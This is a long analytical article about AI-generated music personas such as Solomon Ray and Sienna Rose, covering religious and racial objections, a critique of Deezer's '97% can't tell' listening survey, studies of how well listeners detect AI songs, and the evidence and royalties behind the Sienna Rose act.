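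Rev. Chris Hope, who runs a church consulting firm in Boston, did not object to the technology. He told Axios that AI was an extension of the synthesizers and electronics that churches already use. But Black gospel music comes out of a tradition of testimony, in which real people tell what God has done for them, and a testimony has value because the speaker lived through the events. "If you've never been born, how can you be born again?" Hope asked. April Orgill, a Christian influencer quoted by Relevant, found that the song affected her less once she knew that nobody had struggled with a problem, turned to God for help and then sung about it.

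This is harder for Townsend to answer, because even if God can use any instrument, that does not make an invented life a witness. He can partly reply that "Find Your Rest" began with a real conversation and a real worry about his sister, so there was some experience behind the words. Human gospel singers also perform songs by other writers about troubles the singers may never have had. But a human singer can believe the words and take responsibility for them, which Solomon Ray cannot do because he is not a real person.

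Hope's conclusion was milder than Frank's. He said he didn't mind AI artists existing, but he minded people forgetting the difference. An honest description would largely address that concern, and Townsend had supplied one on Facebook and Instagram but not on Spotify. It would not address Frank's objection, which applies even if every listener knows the singer is AI.

The human Solomon Ray had a different objection. He told Christianity Today that God wants "costly worship" and that someone who has AI generate a song puts none of their heart into it. Townsend's account of regenerating every section suggests that he put some heart into at least the first single. The Christmas EP, which Townsend finished in about a day, fits the objection better.

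These disagreements reflect an older one about what Christian music is for. In the Christianity Today article, Kelsey Kramer McGinnis contrasted Townsend's view of music as a vehicle for the gospel message with Frank's view of it as a way to meet God. If only the message matters, a synthetic voice is no worse than a radio transmitter. McGinnis noted that the Christian music industry has historically leaned towards the first view, which makes it awkward to object now. Churches have argued over musical technology before, and some in the Church of Christ tradition still sing without instruments.

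The argument continued through 2026. Saint-Ulysse objected in *Listening to AI Worship Music Makes Me Jealous* (2026) that AI promises a life without limitations, while God created people with limits for a reason. In September, the singer Natalie Grant warned against letting AI shape spirituality (The Christian Post, *Natalie Grant warns Church on use of AI to shape spirituality*, 2026).

### Digital blackface and a Black creator

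Solomon Ray looks like a Black man and sings in styles that Black Americans created. Mia Moody-Ramirez, a journalism professor at Baylor University who was writing a book on digital blackface, told Axios that AI music was another way to make money by appropriating and commodifying Black people. The term "digital blackface" comes from blackface, the makeup that white performers wore in minstrel shows to caricature Black people.

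Axios described digital blackface as non-Black users exploiting Black people online, often by relying on stereotypes. Merriam-Webster's definition, given in Black Explosion News' *AI-generated videos could worsen racism on the internet, experts say* (2025), is broader in that it doesn't require exploitation. It covers non-Black people who create or use digital depictions of Black people, such as profile pictures or emojis, to express or represent themselves.

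Both definitions require the user to be non-Black, and Townsend is Black, so Solomon Ray is not digital blackface under either. The same recordings and pictures would easily fit Merriam-Webster's definition if a white rapper had made them. The maker's race matters because the term describes a relationship between the user and the people depicted.

People have sometimes used the term more loosely. In 2022, Capitol Records signed and quickly dropped FN Meka, a computer-generated rapper who looked like a Black man. Critics called the character digital blackface even though a Black man had supplied its voice. According to Fortune (2022), the activist group Industry Blackout described it as "an amalgamation of gross stereotypes". An image on Instagram showed a police officer beating the rapper in his cell. The case suggests that a Black contributor's involvement doesn't rule out the charge of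 digital blackface when a company controls the character and the character is a caricature.

Neither condition clearly holds for Solomon Ray. Townsend runs the act himself and collects the royalties. The character is certainly a type, since Townsend asked ChatGPT for a Southern gentleman and gave him a fedora and a gold cross, but he is a respectful one with little in common with FN Meka. A critic could still find the image of a wise, comforting Black man too convenient for an audience that Baptist News Global described as largely white evangelicals. That would be a criticism of the stereotype, which Black artists can also use, and not of digital blackface under the two definitions.

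Moody-Ramirez's point about commodification still applies even though Townsend is Black, because it concerns what is sold and who gets paid. The R&B singer SZA complained that AI was affecting Black music disproportionately and producing "weird, stereotypical struggle music", according to Skiddle's *SZA criticises AI for "disproportionately" affecting Black music*. In ByBlacks, the jazz-trained singer Lala Noel compared AI soul and gospel acts to a modern minstrel show and said they sounded like white people's guesses at what a Black person would say or believe. The article also argued that companies can train their software on Black musicians' work and then offer cheap substitutes for the musicians.

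Noel's comparison fits poorly with lyrics that a Black Mississippian helped write. The argument about training is stronger. Suno trained its system on tens of millions of recordings. Because the system can produce convincing Southern gospel, those recordings must have included people singing it, many of them presumably Black. Townsend paid Suno for every attempt at the song, so the company earned money from imitating those singers, whatever its customer's race, and gave them no say.

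Townsend told Axios that gospel belongs to everyone who "reveres it, respects it, and approaches it with sincerity", and that he meant to add to its legacy, not subtract from it. This is a reasonable defence of his right to work in the style, though few people would deny that right to a Black Christian from Mississippi. It doesn't address paying the singers whose recordings made the voice possible, or getting their permission.

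## What blind listening tests found

On November 12, 2025, the week "Find Your Rest" rose to No. 1, Deezer announced that 97% of people could not tell AI-generated music from human music. The figure came from an online survey that Deezer had commissioned from the market research firm Ipsos. According to Deezer (2025), Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. The survey ran from October 6 to 10, ending ten days before Townsend released the song.

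The survey opened with a blind test in which participants listened to three tracks, two AI-generated and one human-made, and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97% "failed".

News outlets often turned this into a claim about human hearing. The Independent's headline, *Humans can no longer distinguish AI music from real music, study finds*, generalized well beyond the three tracks in the test. In August 2026, BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* still said that only 3% of listeners could hear the difference. The test supports neither claim because of how Deezer counted failures.

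### What the 97% means

Participants passed only if they judged all three tracks correctly, as O'Brien explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* in The Verge. Someone who got two right was counted with someone who got none right. About 270 people, or 3%, passed. Deezer did not publish how many people got two, one or none right.

A score like this means little until it is set against the chance level, the share of right answers that guessing alone would give. If participants could choose only "AI" or "human", a guesser would be right half the time on each track and right on all three with a probability of

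½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%.

If the 9,000 participants had chosen between the two answers by tossing a coin, about 1,125 would have passed, more than four times as many as actually did. In a group this large, luck would rarely change that number by more than a few dozen.

Deezer's announcement does not list the possible answers, and a third option such as "don't know" would change the chance of a perfect score. If all three answers were equally likely, that chance would be 1 in 27, or 3.7%. This is about 333 people, close to the reported result. But the 97% would then include people who admitted they weren't sure as well as people who were confidently wrong.

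Even with only two answers, a result near 3% can arise in at least two ways. The table compares them with pure guessing, using invented figures and assuming that a person's answer on one track doesn't affect their answer on the next.

| What participants did | Right on each AI track | Right on the human track | All three right | Average per track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed between two answers | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
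| Guessed among three answers | 33% | 33% | 3.7% | 33% |
| Heard no difference, but usually answered "human" | 20% | 80% | 3.2% | 40% |
| Often recognised the AI tracks, but mistook the human one for AI | 60% | 8% | 2.9% | 43% |

Deezer would have announced "97% failed" for either of the last two rows. In the second-to-last row, listeners hear nothing that helps them tell the tracks apart. In the last row, they clearly hear a difference, and most of them recognise each AI track, but they fail because nearly everyone mistakes one human recording for AI.

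The published figure is consistent with a much wider range of results than these examples. If everyone who failed got two tracks right, the average score per track would be almost 68%. If everyone who failed got none right, it would be 3%. Results for each track would narrow this range. They would need to show separately how often people recognised the AI tracks and how often they mistook the human one for AI, because a participant who called every track AI would be right two-thirds of the time without being able to hear the difference.

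O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people with the same instructions. One person had a perfect score. Overall, 13 of the 30 answers (43%) were right. That is too few answers to distinguish the result from guessing, and it fits either of the last two rows about equally well. Several people told him afterwards that one of the tracks was so bad, and so obviously AI, that they thought it had to be a trap and wrongly answered that it was real.

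The choice of tracks matters too, since there were only three. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reported that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Neither Deezer's announcement nor O'Brien's article identifies the tracks, so this detail rests on one report. If it is right, some listeners may have taken the sound of 1970 as a sign of real musicians, while others may have heard its oddities as computer errors. With 9,000 participants, the survey measured precisely how people judged these three tracks, but three tracks can't represent music in general, let alone gospel.

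The Independent's article also described the task as picking out the human song. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, so about 3,000 people should have passed. Only 270 did, which would require almost everyone to avoid the right answer. Deezer said that people had to determine whether the tracks were AI-generated, which fits the result much better.

Deezer had a commercial reason to prefer the more alarming version of the results. It had applied for two patents on its detector, software that classifies a recording from its sound, and it advertised itself as the only streaming service that tagged AI-generated songs. The detector and the tags both look more valuable if listeners can't identify AI music by ear. This may explain why the strictest possible score became the headline, though it isn't a reason to think that Ipsos miscounted.

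### What the survey's participants wanted

After the listening test, Ipsos asked participants about AI and music. Of all participants, 71% were surprised by the result, 52% felt uncomfortable about not being able to tell the difference, and 80% agreed that services should clearly mark fully AI-generated music. Among the 6,791 who used streaming services, 73% wanted to know when a service was recommending it.

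Participants were also sceptical about songs like "Find Your Rest" and "Walk My Walk" competing with human recordings. Just over half (52%) said that fully AI-generated songs should not appear in the main charts alongside human-made ones, and only 11% said that charts should treat the two equally. Most thought that AI-generated music should earn lower payouts (69%) and that it threatened musicians' livelihoods (70%). On training, 65% said the law or the industry should not allow companies to use copyrighted material, and 73% called it unethical to generate music from such material without the original artist's clear approval.

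The order of the questions probably shaped these opinions in part. Participants had just struggled with a listening test, which gave them a reason to want a notice on every AI song. A survey that asked about notices first might have found less support than 80%, though likely still a majority.

The streaming users were less hostile when asked what they would do themselves. 66% said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, though 40% said they would skip it without listening and 45% wanted a filter to remove it. An audience like that can make an AI act briefly popular even after everyone knows it is AI.

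### Echoes of Humanity

In a much more informative experiment in Brazil a few months earlier, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025, *Echoes of Humanity*) gave people pairs of songs, one AI-generated and one human-made, and asked which was AI. They varied how similar the two songs were to find out when people can hear the difference, as well as how often.

The AI songs were posted between July 2023 and February 2025 on a Reddit forum where Suno users share their work. Users had presumably chosen results they liked, so the songs were more realistic than those researchers generate for an experiment. The human songs came from a collection that other researchers had assembled in 2019 from Jamendo, a site for independent musicians. No commercial music generator like Suno existed then, so none of these songs could be AI-generated.

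The researchers built two sets of song pairs, neither of which included soul or gospel. For the random set, they picked five AI songs and five human songs, one each in pop, rock, hip-hop, electronic music and metal, and paired them at random, so about four in five pairs crossed genres. For the similar set, software scored how alike each possible pair of songs within the same genre sounded. The researchers then chose ten of the most similar pairs by hand: three electronic, two rock, and one each of classical, ambient, hip-hop, pop and metal.

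Every participant judged two random pairs and two similar pairs, in a shuffled order. This crossover design allows each person's results on similar pairs to be compared with their own results on random pairs. If separate groups had heard each kind of pair, a difference in results might have come from one group being better at the task.

The researchers used a fifth pair to check whether people were paying attention. It matched the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with an AI song whose first line said it was not a human song. Of the 653 people who logged in between June 6 and July 30, 2025, 504 reached this pair, and 337 knew the Beethoven and answered correctly. The researchers also dropped anyone who said they knew one of the other songs, which left 308 people and 1,232 answers. About 73% of those who filled in the final questionnaire spoke Portuguese, half had little or no experience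 of playing an instrument, and the average age was 31.

For each pair, participants could answer that the first song was AI, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell. They named a single song 57% of the time. The researchers calculated accuracy from those answers, so the chance level was 50%:

- On random pairs, people picked the AI song 53% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.
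- On similar pairs, they picked it 66% of the time, well above what luck could explain.
- On similar pairs with lyrics, they picked it 75% of the time. For random pairs, the figure with lyrics was still 53%.

Listeners found similar songs easier to tell apart, probably because similarity removes distractions. If both songs are slow rock with a male singer and the same instruments, the remaining differences are more likely to come from how the recordings were made, such as a voice that never seems to breathe. A metal song and an electronic pop song differ in dozens of ways that have nothing to do with AI. If the pop song is the human one, it may well sound more artificial, because human pop singers often use heavy vocal processing.

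The similar pairs were easier, but the experiment did not directly test this explanation. The two sets contained different songs, and the ten similar pairs may have included AI songs with more obvious flaws. In a statistical model that allowed for the difficulty of each pair, the advantage for similar pairs remained but was less certain, and a gap at least that large would arise by luck about 10% of the time. Simpler versions of the model gave clearer results. The 66% is therefore good evidence about these ten pairs but weaker evidence that similarity always helps.

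Every pair contained exactly one AI song, so "both", "neither" and "can't tell" were always wrong. If those answers count as errors, people were right only 34% of the time. If the researchers had followed Deezer's method and passed only those who got all four pairs right, about 99% of participants would have failed, assuming that everyone was about equally good. Yet when the same people were willing to choose, they picked out the AI song in two out of three similar pairs. This is probably the best demonstration of how little we can learn from a failure rate when passing requires a perfect score.

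### What people listened for

Participants could explain their choices in their own words, and 140 of them left 317 comments. Three researchers read the comments separately and sorted them by topic. Vocals came up most often, followed by lyrics.

One person thought a song was human-made because "I could hear the air in the microphone" on the p's and b's. Others described robotic voices, a noise at the end of each word, or a singer who never seemed to move between chest voice (the lower register) and head voice (the higher one). Some commented on production, such as poor audio quality or how a track spread its instruments between the left and right speakers. People also tended to suspect AI when the lyrics didn't make sense.

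Participants commented on vocals, sound and technical quality more often when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly, even for the difficult random pairs. They cited much the same kinds of clue when calling a song human as when calling one AI, so the presence of a clue did not by itself show which it was. The comments also do not prove how participants decided, because they may have reacted to a general impression first and found a reason afterwards, as people often do.

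Many listeners used lyrics as a clue, but this was not linked to right answers. Lyrics would be a particularly poor guide to Solomon Ray, because Townsend revised them with ChatGPT before Suno generated the vocals. Good lyrics are no evidence of a human singer, since a person can fix a clumsy verse before generating the song. That person has much less control over how the software pronounces consonants.

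### Do musicians hear it better?

In *Echoes of Humanity*, people who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about three and a half times the odds of a right answer compared with those who had played for less than a year, after adjusting for age and other traits. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Older participants did somewhat worse. Formal music education did not help after adjusting for playing experience.

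Earlier research had similar results. *A Comprehensive Survey for Evaluation Methodologies of AI-Generated Music* (2023) describes an experiment by Ferreira and colleagues in which 117 people tried to tell human compositions from the output of five computer models. The researchers divided participants by their experience of classical music, and those with more musical sensitivity did better. But those models were much older than the ones behind Solomon Ray.

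In an experiment reported in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 18 short melodies to 71 people with musical training. Six came from a generator, six were generated and then revised by a composer, and six were written by the composer. Participants chose among these three origins, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. They were right about 45% of the time on the human melodies and close to chance on the other two kinds.

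The material explains much of this. Chang had used an AI coding tool to build a small generator from 16 of the composer's vocal works, to imitate that composer's melodies. It produced only a tune, without singing, lyrics or a finished recording. Trained listeners therefore had to recognise AI from the choice of notes alone, while the experienced players in the Brazilian experiment could listen for breath, consonants and mixing. Together, the results suggest that musicians' advantage comes more from knowing how real performances sound than from judging whether a human wrote a tune. That is a guess, because nobody ran both tests on the same people.

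It would fit the human Solomon Ray, a producer and session musician who said he recognised his namesake's songs as AI. But friends had already told him about an unfamiliar act using his name, so he had far more reason to be suspicious than someone hearing one of the songs in a playlist.

### Newer generators, and the lack of a soul test

People often assume that each new generator is harder to recognise than the last. An older experiment gives a reason for caution. Rahman, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *SONICS*, had three people judge 520 clips, each 25 seconds long, one at a time. They recognised 66% of the AI clips as AI and 78% of the human clips as human. Their success on AI clips depended heavily on the software:

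| Generator | AI clips recognised |
|---|---|
| Suno v2 | 69% |
| Suno v3 | 75% |
| Suno v3.5 | 82% |
| Udio, 130-second version | 55% |
| Udio, 32-second version | 23% |

The newest Suno version was the easiest of the three to detect. Rahman and colleagues noted that Suno often produced mechanical-sounding vocals, whereas Udio could produce several voices at once. The experiment had only three listeners, so the percentages could change a lot in a larger one. Still, the difference between 82% and 23% is large enough to show that some AI music is much easier to recognise than others, and results for one generator's songs may not apply to another's.

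Solomon Ray's first single came out the month after Suno's September 2025 upgrade. The newest AI songs in *Echoes of Humanity* were made seven months before that upgrade, and those in *SONICS* were older still. Deezer did not say in its announcement which software produced its two AI tracks. Songs from the upgraded version may be harder to recognise as AI, which would help explain the link Schomer draws between Suno's upgrades and the growth of AI acts, but none of these experiments measures whether they are.

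Research published in 2026 does not fill this gap. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 peer-reviewed listener studies found in a search up to July 21, 2026. Most measured how much people liked the music or what they felt, and only a few tested whether people could tell if AI had made it. The study closest to ordinary songs compared AI and human Japanese pop, with and without vocals. Its 101 participants had difficulty telling the two apart, yet they rated the human excerpts as more emotionally intense. The AI and human excerpts came from different songs, however, so the human songs may simply have been more intense.

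Another of the 18 studies asked 57 people to distinguish between human tracks, fully AI-generated tracks and tracks made by people with AI. The collaborations were particularly hard to identify. The lyrics of Townsend's gospel songs are partly collaborative, but AI generated the sound, so to someone listening to the voice, the songs are closer to the fully AI-generated group.

He and Sun's table does not list an experiment on gospel or soul singing. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) comes closest, with soul, funk and disco among its 15 styles. The researchers predicted that people would find soul and jazz more human than electronic music. They used only instrumentals, so the experiment did not test the lead vocals that are central to gospel and neo-soul songs. They told one group that the excerpts included both human and AI music and asked them to identify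 each one, but every excerpt was AI-generated. The experiment can therefore measure how often people mistake AI music for human music, but not how well they tell the two apart.

Singing seems to help people recognise AI, as the 75% for similar pairs with lyrics suggests, and this could make AI soul easier to detect. Chorus.fm's *AI Generated Music Is Hard for Humans to Detect* reported a similar pattern from a 2025 listening quiz, in which the average score was 46% and people did worst on some of the instrumental genres. But people's expectations about genre also affect their judgements. Stammer and colleagues cite earlier work in which listeners more readily attributed electronic music to AI, even though humans had composed it. Listeners may be less likely to suspect AI in a style they associate with a warm, experienced human voice. It would take an experiment with matched pairs of AI and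 human gospel recordings to find out which effect is stronger.

### How the tests compare

The tests gave listeners different tasks, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. The figures from *Echoes of Humanity* cover only answers that named one song.

| Experiment | Listeners | Material | Task | Chance level | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 9,000 | 3 tracks, reportedly rock | Get all three right | 12.5% with two answers, 3.7% with three | 3% |
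| O'Brien | 10 | The same 3 tracks | Judge each track | 50% with two answers | 43% |
| Figueiredo and colleagues, random pairs | 308 | 10 songs in five genres | Pick the AI song | 50% | 53% |
| Figueiredo and colleagues, similar pairs | 308 | 20 songs in seven genres | Pick the AI song | 50% | 66% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 3 | 520 short clips | Judge one clip | 50% | 66% of AI clips, 78% of human clips |
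| Chang and Jing | 71, all musically trained | 18 short melodies | Choose among three origins | 33% | About 45% of human melodies, near chance on the rest |

Deezer tested thousands of listeners on only three tracks, while Rahman and colleagues tested only three listeners on hundreds of clips. A reliable figure for the general public would need many listeners and many clips. The available evidence suggests that people can tell AI music from human music somewhat better than by guessing when they hear full recordings under favourable conditions. They lose most of that advantage when the songs differ in style or when they hear only a melody.

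### One song and no warning

Unlike these participants, someone who came across Solomon Ray in a playlist had no second song to compare him with and had not been asked whether he was real. Participants in *Echoes of Humanity* knew that some of the songs were AI-generated, and they spent an average of three minutes on each pair. A listener who is cooking or driving may not pay attention to the singer's consonants at all.

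The warning matters because it changes how likely people think it is that a song is AI-generated. Two out of three tracks in Deezer's test were AI-generated, as were half the songs in the Brazilian pairs. In late 2025, Deezer put fully AI-generated music at only about 0.5% of plays on its service. Among the streaming users in its survey, 58% believed that their service had never recommended such music to them, and another 25% weren't sure.

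When only five in 1,000 songs are AI, even fairly good hearing is of little practical use. The three listeners in *SONICS* recognised 66% of AI songs and wrongly suspected 22% of human ones. At those rates, someone who heard 1,000 songs would correctly suspect about three of the five AI songs and wrongly suspect 219 of the 995 human ones. Only about 1.5% of their suspicions would be right, so it would be sensible to ignore a voice that sounded slightly strange. If 10% of the songs were AI, a quarter of their suspicions would be right, and a slightly strange voice would be worth checking.

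Ordinary listeners have some advantages over people in an experiment. They can replay a song, hear several others by the same act, search for concerts or interviews, and learn from each other. Reddit users who became suspicious of The Velvet Sundown could look for the band's concerts, so they didn't have to prove anything from the sound.

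## Sienna Rose, September 2025 to autumn 2026

In January 2026, a search for Sienna Rose turned up no concerts or interviews, only a large catalogue that seemed to be less than four months old. According to The Star's *Is your new favourite singer AI?* (2026), the BBC counted at least 45 tracks that the act put on streaming services between September 28 and December 5, 2025, or about two every three days.

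### Several singers under one name

Not all of these songs were soul. The music changed as the pictures changed from a redhead with a guitar to a brunette and then to a Black woman. Eastern Eye's *Is Sienna Rose, the popular singer with no public face*, which retells much of the BBC's report, noted that Tidal also credited Sienna Rose with folk and ambient albums from 2025, with different singers on the covers. Whoever runs the act later took older albums off Spotify, but Consequence found them still on Tidal.

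Headphonesty's *A Breakout Pop Artist Went Viral With 2.7 Million Fans* (2026) suggested that the owner erased the white folk singer because she hadn't found an audience. Nobody has confirmed this motive, but it is plausible because a music generator makes a folk album about as cheap to produce as a soul album. One person can release several kinds of music under the same name and keep whichever attracts listeners.

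The deletions probably explain why reports differ on the size of the catalogue. Consequence counted ten albums between September and December. VOI's *The Mystery of Sienna Rose* listed two singles, three EPs and one album since September, and iMusician's *Sienna Rose and the Growing Conversation Around AI Artists* listed three EPs, one album and 36 tracks in all. The lower counts probably cover only what was left on Spotify.

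Even the higher counts are hard to reconcile. Album Blitz's *Sienna Rose* lists nine songs on *The Shape of Tenderness*, the album that includes "Where Your Warmth Begins." Ten albums of that length would hold 90 songs, twice the BBC's minimum. Either several of the albums were EPs or the act released far more than 45 tracks.

The date of the first release is also in dispute. VOI reported that Sienna Rose debuted with a single called "Light on My Skin" on February 9, 2024, and The Star also put the debut in 2024. The Times, however, described the first release as a six-song EP from September 2025. There are at least three ways to explain the earlier date:

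- The date could be wrong. Distributors let customers enter an earlier release date, because musicians often reissue old recordings, and streaming services generally display it without checking.
- The single could belong to somebody else. Streaming services sometimes put a song on the page of another artist with a similar name, and there was a similar name in 2024. Sobehart (2024), in *Sienna-Rose Leans into Love with Latest Single ‘TBH Thinking About You’*, was promoting the pop singles of Sienna-Rose Jerak, a human singer based in Melbourne and Los Angeles. But nothing links Jerak to "Light on My Skin" or to the AI act.
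- Somebody could really have released one song in February 2024 and returned 19 months later with dozens more. This wouldn't make the singer human, since Suno was already available.

September 2025 is the safer starting date for the act as the public knows it. The Star reported that Sienna Rose had faced accusations of being AI since the 2024 debut, but it gave no example, and Stereogum traced the speculation only to 2025.

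### January 2026

On January 12, the singer and actress Selena Gomez posted photos from the Golden Globes on Instagram, set to "Where Your Warmth Begins". Two days later the post had 1.3 million likes, according to The A.V. Club's *The hottest neo-soul artist on Spotify doesn’t exist*.

On January 13, an X user pointed to Gomez's post and wrote that an AI artist had three songs in "the Spotify top 50", adding that they were "pretty sure nobody knows it's an AI artist". Stereogum reproduced the message and identified the chart as the Viral 50 for the USA. The three songs were "Into the Blue", "Safe With You" and "Where Your Warmth Begins".

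Other outlets were less careful about the chart. The A.V. Club repeated that the act had three songs in "the Spotify top 50", which sounds like a list of the most played songs. IBTimes UK's *Is Sienna Rose an AI Singer?* reported that Sienna Rose had topped the viral chart three times, apparently because three of the act's songs were on it. TechRadar described the act as surpassing A$AP Rocky and PinkPantheress on the Spotify charts, though both may still have had many more plays. A TikTok post that iMusician reproduced put two of the songs on the global Viral 50 as well.

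Rolling Stone, Consequence and Stereogum covered the story on January 14, and Rolling Stone wrote in its headline that all signs pointed to Sienna Rose being AI. By then the song was no longer on Gomez's post. Consequence didn't know whether Gomez or her team had removed it, but the timing suggests that the questions about the singer were the reason.

Gomez's post raised the act's fame much more than its chart position. Consequence's figure of 2.7 million monthly listeners on January 14 covered the previous 28 days, and her post could have affected only the last two or three of them, so most of that audience must have found the songs another way. One TikTok user quoted by The Star often listened to the British soul singer Olivia Dean and said that Spotify's recommendations played AI artists whenever her own playlists ended. iMusician thought bots had probably produced some of the early plays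 and so triggered the recommendations. It offered no evidence, and nobody has published data on fake streams for this act.

The Times wrote on January 16 that the singer very likely did not exist. The BBC published the most detailed report on January 17, which included Deezer's finding, the count of 45 tracks and an estimate of the act's earnings.

Then a woman using the name siennarosely appeared on TikTok and Instagram, insisting that she was real. In one video she responded to claims that she didn't exist by saying "I feel real", according to iMusician. A TikTok video captioned "just had to address this", probably the same one, had 2.3 million views when TechRadar saw it. Neither report dates the videos, but the listener counts they quote suggest that the denial appeared around January 20. Other posts promised live shows and hinted at a 2026 tour. LaineyGossip reported that the account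 also shared a single photo of the singer as a child, which drew mocking replies.

The pictures are better evidence than the TikTok account's follower count. iMusician noticed a painting that changed on the wall, meaningless writing on a jersey dress, and a mouth that opened without forming the words of the song. TechRadar described a clip from a podcast with no name and a host whose eyes wandered. TechRadar also found it suspicious that the account had only 3,867 followers, but this is weak evidence, since the account was new and TikTok often shows a video to millions of people who don't follow its creator.

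Some TikTok users claimed that the videos were altered footage of real women, and one said she had found the original woman in one of them. This is plausible, because AI software can replace the person in a video while keeping her movements and the room behind her. It would also explain why the clips looked more natural than earlier AI videos. iMusician treated the claim as unverified.

The people behind the music may not have made these videos. On January 21, The Star reported that the act's Instagram account was deactivated. Headphonesty found an account with reels but no photos, and iMusician traced the singer's social media back only two weeks. Either the owner had started again or someone else had begun posting under the newly famous name. Because nobody verified the accounts, the denial is poor evidence either way about who made the songs.

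### Listeners, plays and royalties

The number of listeners kept rising for at least two weeks after Rolling Stone's article. The highest count comes from *Our AI Song Detector confirms Sienna Rose is AI-generated music* (Handy, 2026), written for Pex, which sells software for identifying music.

| Date of report, 2026 | Monthly listeners on Spotify | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 14 | 2.7 million | Consequence |
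| January 18 | More than 3.1 million | VOI |
| January 21 | More than 3.2 million | The Star |
| January, exact date unknown | 3.6 million | TechRadar |
| January 29 | More than 4.2 million | Handy |
| September | About 438,000 | RouteNote |

The count rose by about 1.5 million in the 15 days after the national coverage began. Some of the new listeners had surely read about the act, and others may have come from recommendations. The total doesn't show how many came from each source or how many people stopped listening over the same period. RouteNote put the peak at just under 4 million, slightly below Handy's figure.

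Total plays were more modest. "Into the Blue", the most popular song, had passed 5 million by January 17, and Inquirer later reported more than 6.5 million. Handy put total streams for the act's releases at more than 20 million. Even if nobody had heard the act before January, that would average fewer than five plays for each of its more than 4.2 million monthly listeners, so many people must have played only one or two songs.

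The BBC estimated that the songs were earning about £2,000 a week, while Geo News' *Who's Sienna Rose?* reported £2,000 a day. As a rough check, the Velvet Sundown's royalties came to about $4 per 1,000 Spotify plays. At that rate, earning £2,000, or about $2,670 at Eastern Eye's exchange rate of $1 million to £750,000, would take about 670,000 plays a week for the BBC's figure or a day for Geo News'.

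In mid-January, Sienna Rose had about 3 million monthly listeners. If each played only one song in the 28 days, that would be 750,000 plays a week, worth about £2,250. The BBC's estimate is therefore believable and may be low. To earn £2,000 a day, the act would have needed almost 19 million plays every four weeks, nearly as many as Handy reported for its releases by the end of January. The act might have earned that much on its best days, but it can't have done so for long. Geo News probably misread a weekly figure as a daily one.

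The distributor and any record company take their shares out of these amounts. £2,000 a week is little money for a record company, but a large return on songs that may have required only a generator subscription and some time. For comparison, Eastern Eye put the cost of developing a K-pop performer at about $1 million a year.

### Could a reclusive human singer explain the evidence?

Eastern Eye acknowledged that Sienna Rose might be a real singer who avoided attention, used a pseudonym or was in a contract dispute. Several of the usual signs of AI would fit such a person just as well.

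Deezer's finding fits least well, although news reports often overstated it. When Stereogum looked on January 14, only one Sienna Rose album on Deezer had an AI tag. She shared that album with Let Babylon Burn, a Norwegian reggae artist whose Spotify biography mentions "AI-enhanced creativity". The tag showed that the album included AI-generated tracks but not which ones, so they could all have been Let Babylon Burn's.

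Deezer then told TechRadar that its software had detected AI in the majority of Sienna Rose's albums and that it had tagged them, so the finding no longer depended on one shared album. TechRadar reported this as all of the act's music. But Headphonesty found tags on every album, so Deezer may have added more in the meantime.

A second result came from Handy, who tested five Sienna Rose songs with Pex's detector and announced that it had confirmed they were AI-generated. Deezer and Pex both had something to gain, since Deezer licenses its detector to other services and Pex had only recently launched its own. But they also had reason to avoid a false accusation, because a real singer with millions of listeners could have come forward and proved them wrong. The two results aren't fully independent, as both detectors may respond to the same traces in the sound.

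If Sienna Rose recorded her songs in the ordinary way, both detectors must have been wrong, and Deezer's must have been wrong about many songs. The results are easier to explain if a real person used a music generator, as some listeners believed, according to TechRadar. That person might write the lyrics, as Telisha Jones does for Xania Monet, or upload her own singing for the software to rework. Neither result can rule out that a person contributed to the recordings.

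The pace of release is weaker evidence of AI than reporters thought, because an upload date doesn't show when a song was recorded. Eastern Eye remarked that even Prince would have struggled to match the pace, but a singer with years of unreleased recordings could have uploaded 45 songs in one autumn. The pace is still more typical of an AI music generator. Christopher Townsend made Solomon Ray's four-song Christmas EP in about a day, and at that rate somebody could make 45 songs in under two weeks. The mix of soul, folk and ambient music also fits a generator better than one singer's old recordings.

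The absence of concerts and interviews doesn't prove that Sienna Rose is AI-generated, since a shy singer would also avoid both and a contract dispute could prevent them. LaineyGossip made a better argument by pointing out that nobody who knew the singer had come forward either. A private person can refuse interviews but can't easily stop old classmates, bandmates and everyone who once heard her sing from talking. These people might not recognise her, though, if the name and the pictures were invented.

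As the months passed, the lack of a verified performer became stronger evidence that Sienna Rose was not a real singer. In January, a newly famous singer might have needed time to decide what to do. By September, RouteNote still could not find a verified performer, despite eight months of publicity and the career that a real singer with millions of listeners could have had.

The pictures of Rose are good evidence that the woman in them isn't the singer, but weaker evidence that the voice is AI-generated. Headphonesty described portraits with soft lighting, closed eyes and the same flawless smoothness in each. A human singer who wanted to hide her identity could generate a face like that, as others wear masks. She would have less reason to generate several faces and change her apparent race along with her musical style, which looks more like an owner choosing a character for a market.

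The sound is the weakest evidence that the music is AI-generated. Listeners complained of a faint hiss, stiff or inconsistent drums, bland lyrics and a singer who never pushed the melody. Human musicians use drum loops too, and many write bland lyrics. A human producer might also add the hiss deliberately. Tape hiss is part of how old soul records sound, and the act's Spotify biography mentions the analog textures of 1960s soul, according to RouteNote.

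Several news reports also confused this audible hiss with the traces that Deezer detects. According to The Star, Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, a researcher at Deezer, told the BBC that people cannot hear those traces and that software finds them with a few mathematical operations.

The A.V. Club thought the song titles and biography revealed that Sienna Rose was AI-generated. Titles on *The Shape of Tenderness* such as "Softest Truth", "Hold Me Where I Mend" and "Carry Me Through the Quiet" could easily have come from a chatbot, and the biography praised a voice that was "tender, expressive, and deeply emotional". But human singers can also use ChatGPT for titles and publicity, and publicists wrote like this long before chatbots existed.

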